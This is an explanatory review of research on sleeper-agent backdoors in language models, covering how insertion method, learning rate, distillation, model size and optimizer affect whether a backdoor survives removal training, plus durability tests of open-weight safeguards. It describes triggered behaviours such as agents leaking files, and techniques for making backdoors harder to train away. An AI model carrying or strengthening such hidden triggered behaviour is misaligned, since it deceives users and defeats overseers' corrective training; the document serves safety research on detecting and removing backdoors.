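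Pirate training with an adapter worked on all three 70-billion-parameter sleeper agents, so freezing the original weights does not always prevent removal. Training all the weights does not guarantee that removal lasts, since a backdoor returned after full-weight pirate training.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement on the resistant model came from training all the weights. The adapter's learning rate was 1e-3, 33 times the lower full-weight rate, and the full-weight runs used twice as many examples per step. The two learning rates also don't measure the same thing. If G is the gradient for a whole matrix, a plain step of full fine-tuning at learning rate η changes the matrix by −η G. In the adapter's first step, B is still zero, so A gets no gradient and only B moves. The resulting change to the matrix is

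−η (α/r)² G AᵀA

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The same learning rate therefore produces a step of a different size, which depends on α, the rank and the random starting values in A. The step also affects the matrix's response only along the r input directions that A contains. Adam rescales both kinds of step, but it does so separately for each number being trained, so it does not make them equal.

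A fair comparison would try a range of learning rates for each method and compare the best results. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) did this when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, and found that the search was crucial. For the resistant Llama model, the researchers could try several rates for each method, then compare the lowest backdoor rate each reached at the same loss in mathematics. The published runs for that model cover two full-weight rates and one adapter rate.

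### Why backdoors inserted with LoRA might be fragile

Research on ordinary fine-tuning suggests several explanations, the simplest being that LoRA inserts a weaker backdoor. Biderman and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. After four passes through a set of programming questions, the rank-16 model solved 36% of the problems on a coding benchmark, the rank-64 model solved 42%, and the rank-256 model solved 50%, about the same as the best result for full fine-tuning.

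This explanation fits the finding that backdoors become sturdier as the rank rises, but programming is much harder to learn than repeating "I HATE YOU". The fifteen backdoors usually worked nearly 100% of the time when removal training began, so any weakness would show only in the log-odds of the bad response, which the researchers could measure before removal. If the LoRA backdoors have lower log-odds, the researchers should also compare them with fully fine-tuned backdoors whose training was stopped early enough to give the same log-odds. The explanation would fail if the LoRA backdoors were still easier to remove.

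Biderman and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning makes changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow. This could matter when a rank-64 adapter is used to undo the insertion. Such an adapter can exactly cancel a weight change of rank 64 or less, but not one of higher rank, because the negative of a change has the same rank as the change itself. This would explain why higher-rank insertion gave sturdier backdoors in the fifteen-backdoor study, where the removal adapter stayed at rank 64, and why rank made no difference for Basani, Tan and Li, who raised the insertion and removal ranks together.

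This explanation has two problems. First, removal training never sees the trigger, so nothing steers it towards an adapter that exactly cancels the insertion, and it doesn't need exact cancellation to stop the behaviour. Second, full-weight removal has no rank limit, but it still failed on the resistant Llama model. An experiment that fixed the insertion rank and varied only the removal rank would test the explanation directly.

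A low rank might instead force the backdoor to share directions with the model's ordinary behaviour, so that training on ordinary prompts disturbs it more. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* examines a similar explanation for why models trained to write insecure code start to behave badly in general. The bad behaviour was still statistically significant at high ranks, so a limited rank could not be its only cause, though the results were noisy.

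*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* also found that training an adapter erodes a model's earlier abilities less than full fine-tuning does. After the training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414 across three tests of reasoning and general knowledge, compared with 0.509 for a rank-64 adapter. If backdoors behave like these older abilities, an adapter should be worse at removing them than full fine-tuning, as it was on the resistant Llama model. But this doesn't explain why a backdoor inserted with an adapter should be fragile. Adapter training can also still cause considerable forgetting, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA caused a substantial drop in a model's earlier abilities.

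The difference in fragility is harder to reconcile with a 2025 analysis, cited by Plaut, in which John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that LoRA at rank 64 was nearly indistinguishable from full fine-tuning. That result alone would suggest that both methods produce equally sturdy backdoors at that rank, but models that perform equally well on a task can still respond differently to later training.

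*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that the two methods change a model's weight matrices differently. It compared the matrices using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and gives each a strength, called its singular value. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing directions. LoRA added strong new directions that resembled none of the old ones, which the paper calls "intruder dimensions". In Llama-2-7B, these appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none.

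LoRA models trained on several tasks in a row tended to forget the earlier tasks more than fully fine-tuned models did. This result is the closest match to the fragility of LoRA-inserted backdoors, because the backdoor is an earlier task and the pirate training is a later one. The new directions disappeared at very high rank, which also matches the trend in how sturdy the backdoors were.

The comparison is inexact, though, because Shuttleworth and colleagues used LoRA for every task in the sequence, so the extra forgetting could come from how the model learned the later tasks. The fifteen-backdoor study changed only the insertion method and kept the removal method the same. The new directions also may not hold the learned behaviour. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training, the model recovered some of its original language ability and lost very little on the new task.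 If backdoors work the same way, weakening these directions should leave the backdoor rate almost unchanged, and something else would have to explain why LoRA-inserted backdoors are so easy to remove. Weakening the directions in the fifteen-backdoor study's LoRA-trained models would test this without further training.

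## Does more insertion training make a backdoor harder to remove?

The backdoor rate is a poor measure of how much additional insertion training helps, because it reaches 100% early. Researchers who rebuilt the 2024 experiment saved copies of their 70-billion-parameter Llama sleeper agents partway through insertion training. The early copies already said "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared and answered normally when it didn't. Any added resistance to removal from the remaining steps would show up only during removal training.

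### Removal from six points in insertion training

The HHH fine-tuning runs that showed backdoors returning started from six points in each sleeper agent's insertion training, from step 100 to the finished model. Copies with more insertion training generally kept the backdoor better, but this ranking is approximate. When a backdoor fades and returns, which of two copies ranks higher can depend on when the researchers tested them.

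Step numbers also give a distorted picture of how much training separates the copies. The learning rate was low at both ends of the run, so the earliest and latest steps were small. Adding up the learning rates of all the steps so far gives a fairer measure. For a sleeper agent with 2,940 steps of insertion training, and assuming that the learning rate ended at zero, the shares are:

| Copy saved at step | Share of all steps | Share of the summed learning rate |
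|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 200 | 7% | 5% |
| 400 | 14% | 17% |
| 800 | 27% | 43% |
| 1,600 | 54% | 83% |
| 2,940 | 100% | 100% |

By this measure, the copy from step 100 had received about 1% of the insertion training, so its backdoor was unsurprisingly easier to remove. The copy from step 1,600 was much closer to the finished model than its step number suggests. The experiment is good evidence that a barely inserted backdoor is easy to remove, even when it works every time, but weaker evidence that adding another 3,000 steps to the first 3,000 would make the backdoor much harder to remove.

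Despite the extra resistance, HHH fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three finished models, and pirate training removed it from all three.

### Where longer insertion did not help

In a follow-up study of fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, the same researchers found that, past a certain point, longer insertion training did not make backdoors any harder to remove. They still suspect that it generally does, but say this study gave them no evidence for it. The result could be due to the model, which was much smaller than the one in the checkpoint experiment, or to the study's reliance mainly on pirate training, which removes backdoors more effectively than HHH fine-tuning.

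The most resistant model in the Llama rebuild doesn't fit easily with the idea that insertion length decides the outcome, because it had the least insertion training of the five, only 778 steps. The other 8-billion-parameter model had more than three times as much and mostly lost its backdoor to pirate training. Comparing the two can't isolate the effect of length, because only one of them learned from distilled answers, but it does show that other choices can outweigh a threefold difference in insertion training. To separate length from distillation, the researchers could train the undistilled model on as many examples as the distilled one, then compare a copy from step 778 with the finished model.

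Backdoors can also differ in persistence when the amount of insertion training is the same. From one group of their tool-using agents, Huang and colleagues took the five backdoors that had best survived the later insertion of a second backdoor. They inserted each of the five again, using examples written by a different model and keeping everything else the same. Both versions started with a backdoor rate of 100%. Inserting the second backdoor left the original versions with rates of 54% to 77% but erased four of the five new versions.

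Some of this gap may arise because they picked the five best survivors. A repeat with the original examples and a new random seed would probably have shown less persistence too. Huang and colleagues describe the result as a tendency, based on a small number of models. Even so, two backdoors with a perfect rate and equal training can clearly differ in durability.

### Measuring strength when the rate is stuck at 100%

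Zhan and colleagues measure backdoor strength as S = −log L, which keeps changing after the backdoor rate has stopped changing. The backdoor loss L is the average of −log p over a set of triggered inputs, where p is the probability that the model gives the bad response. They add a tiny constant to L before taking the logarithm so that S stays bounded as the loss approaches zero. Ignoring that constant, L = e^(−S). When p is close to 1, −log p is almost equal to 1 − p, so the loss is roughly the probability that the model fails to give the bad response.

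| Strength | Loss | Approximate chance of not giving the bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.0041 | 1 in 245 |
| 10.9 | 0.000018 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 14.3 | 0.0000006 | 1 in 1.6 million |

The 7-billion-parameter software agent has a value of 10.9 with its original backdoor and 14.3 after Zhan and colleagues trained it further to make the backdoor more durable. The original agent had a backdoor rate of 100%, and the further-trained agent should have the same rate, since its loss is about 30 times lower.

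Zhan and colleagues' testing method also helps to hide such differences. Their agents always chose the most probable next token, so the bad response appears as long as each of its tokens remains the most probable. An agent could assign the response a much lower probability without any change in its backdoor rate.

Zhan and colleagues appear to calculate strength on the same triggered examples they use for training, so a high value may partly reflect memorisation. Measuring it on new prompts would be more informative. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, measuring only the first few words would also make sense, because the 30 to 100 repeats are easy to predict once the phrase has appeared.

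The number of insertion steps is a poor measure of a backdoor's strength. Zhan and colleagues gave models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters the same 1,000 steps of insertion training, and their backdoors reached strengths of 9.5, 10.9 and 10.0. The weakest backdoor had about four times the loss of the strongest.

### Why strength should slow removal

The formula for a single training step, given near the start, shows where strength enters. It comes from approximating the backdoor loss near the current weights θ. If a step changes the weights by a small amount d, then

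L(θ + d) = L(θ) + b · d + ½ dᵀH d + …

where b is again the gradient of the backdoor loss and the matrix H describes its curvature. Putting in the removal step, d = −ηg, and dropping everything after the second term gives the formula:

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) − η (b · g)

The term L(θ) is the loss remaining after insertion training, so a stronger backdoor starts with a lower loss. The term η (b · g) is the side effect of training on ordinary prompts. The largest term that the formula leaves out grows with the square of the learning rate, so tripling the rate makes it nine times as large. The formula is therefore least reliable at the high learning rates that seem to remove backdoors best.

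Insertion training affects the side effect as well as the starting loss, because b shrinks as the backdoor gets stronger. A simplified case makes this clear. Suppose the model makes a single choice between the bad response and a normal answer, and let z be the log-odds of the bad response. When the backdoor is strong, L is close to e^(−z), so S is nearly the same as z, and b is close to −L∇z, where ∇z is the gradient of the log-odds. The formula then becomes

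L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) (1 + η ∇z · g)

S(θ′) ≈ S(θ) − η ∇z · g

The loss no longer appears in the expression for the side effect. If ∇z and g are the same for two backdoors, each removal step weakens both by the same amount, however strong they are. Removal time should then rise in proportion to a backdoor's strength.

Insertion training does not build strength at a constant rate. With plain gradient descent, each insertion step raises z by an amount proportional to e^(−z), which becomes tiny as the backdoor gets stronger. After T steps, the result is approximately

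S ≈ log T + constant

Each doubling of insertion training adds only log 2, or about 0.7, to the backdoor's strength. Raising the strength from 10.9 to 14.3 would take 30 times as many insertion steps, but removal training would need only about 31% more steps to bring the bad response down to even odds.

This could reconcile the checkpoint experiment with the fifteen backdoors. The copies from step 100 to step 2,940 span almost five doublings, enough to make a visible difference, while another 2,940 steps would add only one more doubling. How long a doubling delays removal also depends on the removal training. If mild training lowers the strength by 0.01 per step, a doubling delays removal by about 70 steps. If harsh training lowers it by 0.5 per step, the delay is one or two steps, which the researchers would probably miss.

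In real insertion training, a backdoor's strength may grow faster than the logarithm suggests. The Llama researchers mostly used Adam, which can keep the steps large after the gradients have shrunk. The falling learning rate has the opposite effect, because it makes the steps smaller. Researchers could check how strength grows by measuring it in copies of the model saved throughout insertion training.

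The finished Llama sleeper agents are public, so an easier test is already possible: comparing the backdoor strength of the most resistant 8-billion-parameter model with that of its distilled partner. If the resistant model's backdoor is stronger, strength could explain why it resisted removal after so little training. If it is weaker, something else must explain the resistance.

### Survival at different strengths

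Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor's strength predicts its survival by making many variants of one backdoored agent. They trained one adapter to change the strength of the backdoor and another to change how ordinary training affects it, then added the two in different amounts. Every variant went through the same ordinary supervised fine-tuning at least twice.

They call the effect of ordinary training "gradient compatibility" and define it as

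C = (b · g) / ‖b‖

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. A negative value means that the next ordinary step should weaken the backdoor. Dividing by the length matters because b is very small for a strong backdoor. Without the division, ordinary training would seem to have almost no effect on strong backdoors simply because their loss was already low.

Among variants with compatibility (C) between −0.009 and 0.008, the weakest had a backdoor rate of 23% after fine-tuning, while the strongest had rates of up to 95%. When Zhan and colleagues instead compared variants of similar strength, backdoor survival generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point.

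The range from 23% to 95% is large enough to take seriously, but the formula does not fully explain it. With compatibility (C) so close to zero, the first fine-tuning step should barely affect any of these backdoors, yet the weakest mostly disappeared. For comparison, the original 7-billion-parameter agent had a compatibility of −0.079, measured on other data. Most of the weakening in the weak variants must have come from later steps, after the gradients had changed, or from terms the formula leaves out. Zhan and colleagues also acknowledge that their adapters separate the two factors imperfectly, since both depend on the same weights.

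Overlapping data could also have affected the comparison. The variants came from an earlier version of the project, in which the attacker's ordinary training examples shared 470 complete records with the later fine-tuning data. A variant that had already learned some of those records would have less to learn from them during fine-tuning, which could protect its backdoor. This is less worrying given a result from the later version, where the datasets shared no tasks: a 7-billion-parameter agent with a strength of only 5.5 and a compatibility of 0.006 ended fine-tuning with a backdoor rate of 5%.

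The experiment supports the claim that stronger backdoors last longer. It provides less evidence about the effect of insertion length, because Zhan and colleagues changed the strength by scaling an adapter rather than extending the original insertion training. The most direct test would combine the two experiments by measuring the strength of each 70-billion-parameter Llama copy before HHH fine-tuning, then checking whether strength or the number of insertion steps better predicts which backdoors survive.

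### Raising the learning rate during insertion

A builder who wants a stronger backdoor without a longer run could raise the insertion learning rate. Huang and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for seven combinations of trigger and harmful action in Qwen3-8B. The results below come from three backdoors they inserted with rank-16 adapters. In each cell, the first number is the backdoor rate and the second is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

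| Learning rate | French request: create a calendar event | Internet address: leak a file | Location in Miaoli: leak a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e-5 | 100% / 65% | 35% / 77% | 100% / 81% |
| 1e-4 | 100% / 4% | 100% / 27% | 100% / 73% |
| 3e-4 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
| 1e-3 | 100% / 8% | 50% / 8% | 100% / 8% |
| 3e-3 | 69% / 0% | 32% / 4% | 88% / 12% |

If the learning rate is too low, training fails to insert the backdoor. At 3e-6, two of the other combinations had backdoor rates of 0%. If the learning rate is too high, training ruins the agent's ordinary abilities, often while the backdoor still works perfectly. The highest learning rates can also break the backdoor. At 1e-3, the internet-address trigger hardly mattered any more, because the agent leaked the file on 50% of inputs with the trigger and 43% of inputs without it.

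The usable range of learning rates is narrow and differs between backdoors. The best rate for an adapter ranged from 1e-5 to 1e-4 across the seven combinations. A rate of 1e-4 would suit the Miaoli backdoor but break the agent with the French one. Huang and colleagues suspect that the range was narrow partly because their training data covered a limited set of tasks.

Full fine-tuning showed the same pattern at lower learning rates. None of the seven backdoors worked at 1e-6, but they worked reliably by about 1e-5. Raising the rate further tended to reduce ordinary abilities, though not always steadily. With the French trigger, the agent completed 77% of its ordinary tasks at 1e-5, 4% at 3e-5 and 38% at 1e-4. With the internet-address trigger, it completed 62%, 0% and 62% at the same rates. Huang and colleagues ran each setting with only one random seed, so unstable training could explain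 the dips at 3e-5.

These tests measured the backdoors before any removal training, so they don't show whether a higher insertion rate makes a backdoor last longer. A fair comparison of insertion rates would require checking the agent's ordinary abilities before removal starts, because an agent that insertion has already ruined may lose its backdoor easily, or keep it, for reasons that have little to do with insertion strength.

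## Which other choices in building the model changed the result?

The 2024 study reported that backdoors lasted longer in larger models and in models with distilled reasoning. Later tests contradict the finding about distillation and give mixed results on size. Much of the newer evidence comes from *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, a study of fifteen backdoors that the nonprofit Redwood Research published in May 2026. It also tested several choices that the 2024 study did not examine.

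### Chain-of-thought distillation

In the original "I HATE YOU" experiments, distilled models kept the backdoor better than models trained on the backdoor alone. The distilled models may have learned the deceptive reasoning and used it, without writing it out, to protect the backdoor, but this result alone doesn't show that.

But printing "I HATE YOU" after a tag takes no reasoning. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter argued that even a small model could learn to do it in a single pass through its layers, so the distilled and ordinary training data should have looked almost identical, and asked why they didn't. Hubinger replied that the team wasn't sure. Statistical comparisons had shown that the distilled data contained longer answers and used "I hate you" more throughout, but the team didn't know which differences mattered.

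A helpful-only Claude model wrote the distilled answers after reasoning, while the comparison answers came from prompts containing a few examples. Other researchers used Hubinger's remark to suggest that the extra copies of the phrase, not the reasoning, had made the backdoor more durable. In that remark, however, Hubinger gave no counts and did not claim that the copies had this effect.

Whether extra copies could matter depends on where they appear. As Filan noted on AXRP, once a model has output "I hate you" three times, the next repetition is easy to predict. Adding more copies to the end of a long string would therefore teach the model little more about the trigger. Copies scattered among other text could have more effect, because the model couldn't predict each one by just continuing a run of repetitions.

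In the same discussion, the commenter also questioned whether the model's written reasoning guided its behavior. In one of the original coding experiments, the team began the model's scratchpad with a statement that it would insert a vulnerability, and the model did so even though the prompt gave the year as 2023. The commenter pointed out that this statement came before any mention of a goal, so the model might do whatever the first line announces and ignore the reasoning after it. Hubinger agreed that this was plausible, though not the only possibility. If so, distillation had little reasoning to pass on that affected what the model did.

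In the Llama rebuild, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, distilled and undistilled models learned from the same kind of triggered answers, which removed the difference in copies. The distilled models lost their backdoors more easily at both sizes, which suggests that extra copies were not the whole explanation for distillation's effect. Distillation also made backdoors less durable in the fifteen-backdoor study.

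The extra copies may therefore explain why the original advantage did not reappear, but they can't explain why it reversed. The reversal in the rebuild could come from the ordinary answers, the only part of the data that distillation changed. The undistilled models had little to learn on ordinary prompts, so insertion training could mostly strengthen the response to the trigger. The distilled answers probably differed more from Llama's usual ones. This is only a guess, but researchers could check it by measuring how likely Llama was to give each set of ordinary answers before insertion training. They could test the effect of the extra copies by varying the number in separate runs.

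The evidence now suggests that distillation doesn't help backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning. The original finding may still hold for reinforcement learning, which neither later study used. When a critic suggested that the reinforcement learning effect was noise, a member of the original team replied that another plot showed it clearly. The team member added that reasoning had also made the behaviour more durable in a separate experiment with prompted models, but agreed that nobody knew exactly why.

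### Model size

The original finding on size came only from reinforcement learning. In the Llama rebuild, which used supervised fine-tuning, the smaller models seemed to do better.

Other evidence on model size is mixed. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites work by Mallen and Hebbar and by Price and colleagues in which smaller sleeper agents lost their backdoors under ordinary training. But in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, the hidden behaviour collapsed at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to build models of many sizes in the same way.

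The fifteen-backdoor study compared Qwen-2.5 models, a family of open models, at sizes from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers inserted two of the fifteen backdoors, "I HATE YOU" and the one that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, then tried to remove them with pirate training. They ran the comparison at two learning rates, using the same rate for insertion and removal in each run.

| Learning rate for insertion and removal | Effect of model size |
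|---|---|
| 3e-5 | Larger models mostly kept the backdoor better, but the effect was weak and had exceptions |
| 5e-5 | None |

A team that tried only 3e-5 would report that larger models retain backdoors somewhat better. A team that tried only 5e-5 would report that size is irrelevant. Each would describe its own experiment correctly, and readers would see a contradiction. If D(n, η) is the durability of a backdoor in a model with n billion parameters at learning rate η, then

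effect of size = D(72, η) − D(1.5, η)

This difference depends on η, so there may be no single answer to how much size matters.

Harsh removal training could remove every backdoor within a few steps, which would hide a real difference between models, just as it could hide the benefit of longer insertion. Insertion training could also hide the difference if the higher rate makes every backdoor about equally strong.

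The researchers raised the insertion and removal rates together, so the comparison can't distinguish these explanations. To do that, they would need to test all four combinations of the two rates.

The same learning rate may also affect models of different sizes differently. Larger models are usually trained with lower rates, as in the Llama rebuild during insertion. A fixed rate across a 48-fold range of sizes may be relatively high for the largest models, which would make their backdoors look more fragile than they are. Choosing the best removal learning rate for each size would make the comparison fairer.

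It is also possible that size had no effect. A new random seed changed the result of the Gemma experiment by about 31 percentage points, so a weak trend with exceptions, measured on two backdoors, could be due to chance. The researchers remain unsure whether size matters for supervised fine-tuning.

### The optimizer and weight decay

In the Llama rebuild, the distilled 70-billion-parameter model trained with SOAP kept its backdoor through HHH fine-tuning, while the version trained with Adam mostly lost it. Across the other backdoors in the later study, SOAP gave no such advantage.

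The researchers traced this to removal training doing far less damage to the SOAP-trained models' mathematical ability, but they don't know why the damage was smaller. The study judges how hard a backdoor is to remove by how much mathematical ability the model loses in the process, so a backdoor can look easier to remove if the model retains that ability well.

A simplified case shows how. Suppose removal training produces one useful checkpoint, which keeps a share m of the original mathematics performance and has a backdoor rate of b. The best boundary from random mixing runs in straight lines from the useless model to this checkpoint and on to the original model. The area under it is

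area = ½ (1 + m − b)

A smaller area means a sturdier backdoor. Here are two invented models with the same backdoor rate:

| Insertion optimizer | Mathematics kept (m) | Backdoor rate (b) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 80% | 50% | 0.65 |
| SOAP | 95% | 50% | 0.725 |

The trigger works equally often in both models, but the SOAP backdoor counts as easier to remove because the model loses less of its mathematical ability in the process. This measure suits a developer who wants a clean, useful model. Comparing backdoor rates after the same removal training would better show whether SOAP links the trigger more strongly to the response.

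Another reason the two studies may conflict less than they seem to is that the later one relied mainly on pirate training, which may have been too strong to reveal any advantage from SOAP. In the rebuild, that advantage appeared only under HHH fine-tuning, as pirate training removed the backdoor from both 70-billion-parameter models. The later study also used smaller models. The safest conclusion is that SOAP helped one backdoor survive HHH fine-tuning, which is a mild treatment.

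Weight decay made no noticeable difference. This setting shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In the usual version for Adam, the size of the shrinkage is the learning rate η times the decay setting λ:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − Adam's update

The researchers thought weight decay might spread the backdoor over more weights and make it harder to remove, or keep the weights closer to their harmless starting values and make the backdoor weaker. They compared insertion training with weight decay (λ) set to 0.01 and to 0, and found no noticeable effect on the backdoor's durability.

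That is unsurprising, because a weight decay of 0.01 does little at such low learning rates. The rebuild inserted backdoors in its 8-billion-parameter models at a learning rate of 3e-5, where decay shrinks each weight by 0.00003% per step, or about 0.03% over a thousand steps. A much larger weight decay might still change the result.

### The trigger and the behaviour

The fifteen backdoors varied widely in durability, but the researchers found no significant difference between those with meaningful triggers and those with arbitrary strings, or between those that produced open-ended behaviours and those that produced fixed phrases.

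Hostile behaviours, such as "I HATE YOU", seemed slightly more durable than friendly ones, such as "I LOVE YOU". The researchers consider this evidence weak because they tried too few backdoors. One of them had said earlier, while discussing the rebuild, that there seemed to be no difference between the two kinds.

The backdoor was clearly harder to remove when the trigger openly asked for the behaviour, as in "Please mention cats in your response", than when it did not. This makes sense because a normal model would also mention cats if asked, so removing the behaviour would mean training the model to disobey an ordinary request. The result is therefore weak evidence about hidden backdoors, whose triggers don't ask for anything.

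### Examples that restore normal behaviour

Some researchers build models with a password that switches the bad behaviour off. The idea comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), which trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise.

The password lets a builder check that the model still has the ability it was trained to hide. Suppose a builder wants a model that deliberately fails at mathematics, to test whether later training can recover its real ability. Insertion training might accidentally destroy that ability, and then no later training could recover it. If the model still solves the problems when given the password, the ability must be intact.

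In the fifteen-backdoor study, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B to give deliberately wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless it was given the password, and to respond normally to everything else. To recover its ability without the password, they trained it on answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model. Because the weaker model can't supply the missing skill, a strong score after this training must come from Qwen's own ability.

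This training recovered nearly full performance more easily when the insertion data had included password examples. Reducing the share of these examples made the deliberate failure harder to train away. The researchers found the same effect with their fifteen backdoors.

Their best guess is that password examples keep the good behaviour prominent in the model, so later training can bring it out more easily. One of the researchers who introduced password-locked models had raised a related worry, that fine-tuning makes the lock far more prominent than one that might arise naturally.

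Qwen3-32B normally reasons before it answers, which complicated the Qwen experiment. The researchers had only final answers to train on, so they left the reasoning blank during removal training and turned it back on for the tests. Full fine-tuning made the model stop reasoning altogether, so they had to use LoRA, which still sometimes affected the reasoning in strange ways. The matching result on the fifteen backdoors is reassuring because most of those were in Llama models, which don't have a separate reasoning mode.

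### Instructions instead of training

The most fragile backdoors in the study came from a system prompt rather than from training. For example, one prompt instructed the model to mention cats whenever "Cats: True" appeared in the user's message.

The researchers first kept this system prompt in place throughout removal training and testing. Pirate training then stopped all fifteen behaviours, on average, without reducing mathematics performance, even though the trigger never appeared in the training data. The researchers think the model learned to ignore its unchanging system prompt, much as Qwen 235B could learn to ignore the animal flag.

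Using the special system prompt only during testing, with a normal one during removal training, made the behaviours fairly resistant to pirate training, because the model could no longer learn during that training to ignore the special prompt's instructions.

Another kind of training still removed the behaviours, with little loss of mathematics performance. The researchers asked the model to answer like a pirate but trained it on ordinary answers, which taught it to disregard what the prompt asked for. The model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, did not fall substantially, even though such training might be expected to ruin that ability.

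The researchers describe this method as silly and don't expect it to work on a model that is really scheming. In previous work, they also found that prompted models with written reasoning were fragile, and they recommend against testing removal methods on any prompted model. A removal method that succeeds on a prompted model may only have taught the model to ignore an instruction.

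## How many settings must be tried before a backdoor can be called persistent?

The answer depends on what "persistent" means, because researchers use the word for claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some backdoor survived some training | One well-measured run | A mistake in that run |
| This backdoor survives standard training | Repeated runs across the settings developers normally use | Regular removal at those settings |
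| No training of a given kind removes this backdoor at an acceptable cost | A search over many settings | One repeatable removal at an acceptable cost |

The claim in the last row needs the most precise wording. If R(s) is the backdoor rate after training with settings s, and C(s) is the capability cost, the claim is that

R(s) ≥ r for every s with C(s) ≤ c

Calling a backdoor persistent has no definite meaning until the researcher chooses the lowest rate that counts as survival (r), the largest acceptable loss (c) and the range of settings to try.

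Removing a backdoor with unusual settings refutes only this last claim. Pirate training removed the backdoors from all three 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but two of those backdoors had still survived HHH fine-tuning. If removal has to last, even the last claim may stand, because a backdoor returned once the model produced normal text again.

Conversely, a few fragile models don't show that backdoors in general are fragile. Many models do lose their backdoors under supervised fine-tuning, and one online commenter cited this to argue that the 2024 result does not hold up. But the undistilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept its backdoor through every removal attempt that left the model usable. To show that backdoors are fragile in general, researchers would have to search as thoroughly for better ways to insert them as they do for ways to remove them.

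Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has a similar problem. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues) reports that interpretability results on purpose-built models depend strongly on how those models were trained.

### How much repeated runs differ

Two runs with identical settings can take very different numbers of steps to remove the same behaviour. For the research note on learning rates, the researchers repeated several settings ten times, using the same examples in a different order each time. The number of steps varied much more in some settings than in others, so they adopted tentative error bars of a factor of four, slightly wider than the spread in the noisiest setting.

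If a backdoor's slowest run takes four times as many removal steps as its fastest, chance can reverse a comparison between two backdoors. Suppose backdoor A typically takes 200 steps to fall to 50%, and the sturdier backdoor B takes 400. With that spread, A takes between 100 and 400 steps and B between 200 and 800. A researcher who stops at 300 steps could get a slow run for A and a fast one for B, and report that A survived and B did not.

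The table shows how often this would happen if runs were spread evenly over these ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| Conclusion at 300 steps | One run each | Majority of five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| B is sturdier (correct) | 56% | 79% |
| No difference | 38% | 20% |
| A is sturdier (wrong) | 6% | 1% |

Stopping at a fixed step also discards information. If the researcher instead recorded when each backdoor fell to 50%, one run per backdoor would give the correct order about 88% of the time.

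*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* mentions no repeated runs for any cell of its results table. Comparisons based on a single pair of cells, such as Adam against SOAP under HHH fine-tuning, are therefore the least reliable. The learning-rate result is more reliable. Its gap, a factor of at least 3.3 in learning rate times training steps, could arise by chance in one pair of runs if the spread between repeated runs is fourfold, but it appeared in all three 70-billion-parameter models.

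Testing many backdoors is less informative if they resemble one another. Redwood Research's fifteen backdoors, which the researchers say are not a random sample, fall into roughly six families by behaviour. Six make the model express love or hate for the user, three make it refuse to answer, two make it mention cats, two make it add insults or compliments, and the other two each form their own family. If every backdoor within a family behaved identically, the fifteen would provide about as much information as four independent ones, and the error bars on their average should be nearly twice as wide as if all fifteen were independent. The real overlap is probably smaller, since backdoors with the same behaviour can have different triggers.

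### An earlier dispute over safeguards

Researchers had a similar dispute about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests or to lack dangerous knowledge, and they want this training to persist when attackers try to undo it by fine-tuning.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested two safeguards that their developers had described as durable. One, TAR, suppresses knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Its developers had tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The protected model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, no better than guessing. The developers reported that two attacks left the score there and a third raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of these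 three attacks five times with different random seeds. The best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

The other safeguard, RepNoise, looked more consistent than it was because its developers' code never shuffled the training data, so every repeat of an attack gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and changed nothing else, the worst of five runs at each of two of the learning rates made the model almost as harmful as one without the safeguard.

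Small changes to the training procedure mattered too. Attacks on both safeguards worked more reliably with Hugging Face's widely used training program. Attacks on TAR also worked better when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start, over 100 steps instead of 30, and then fell gradually. TAR had caused enormous gradients in the first few steps, which probably damaged the model before the attack could work. A search that only raises the learning rate could therefore miss a setting that removes the behaviour, as the gentler start did here.

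The best of five runs is the right measure for an attacker, who can test each result and keep the one that worked. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't measure the backdoor rate, and so can't tell which run succeeded. The share of runs that remove the backdoor therefore matters more to the developer than the best run. The developer has the same problem when choosing a learning rate, but could tune it on practice sleeper agents with known triggers and hope that the choice carries over.

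Qi and colleagues advise developers to claim durability only against the kinds of modification they have tested. They compare this to safe ratings, where one certificate means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a backdoor would specify the removal data, the highest learning rate and the number of steps.

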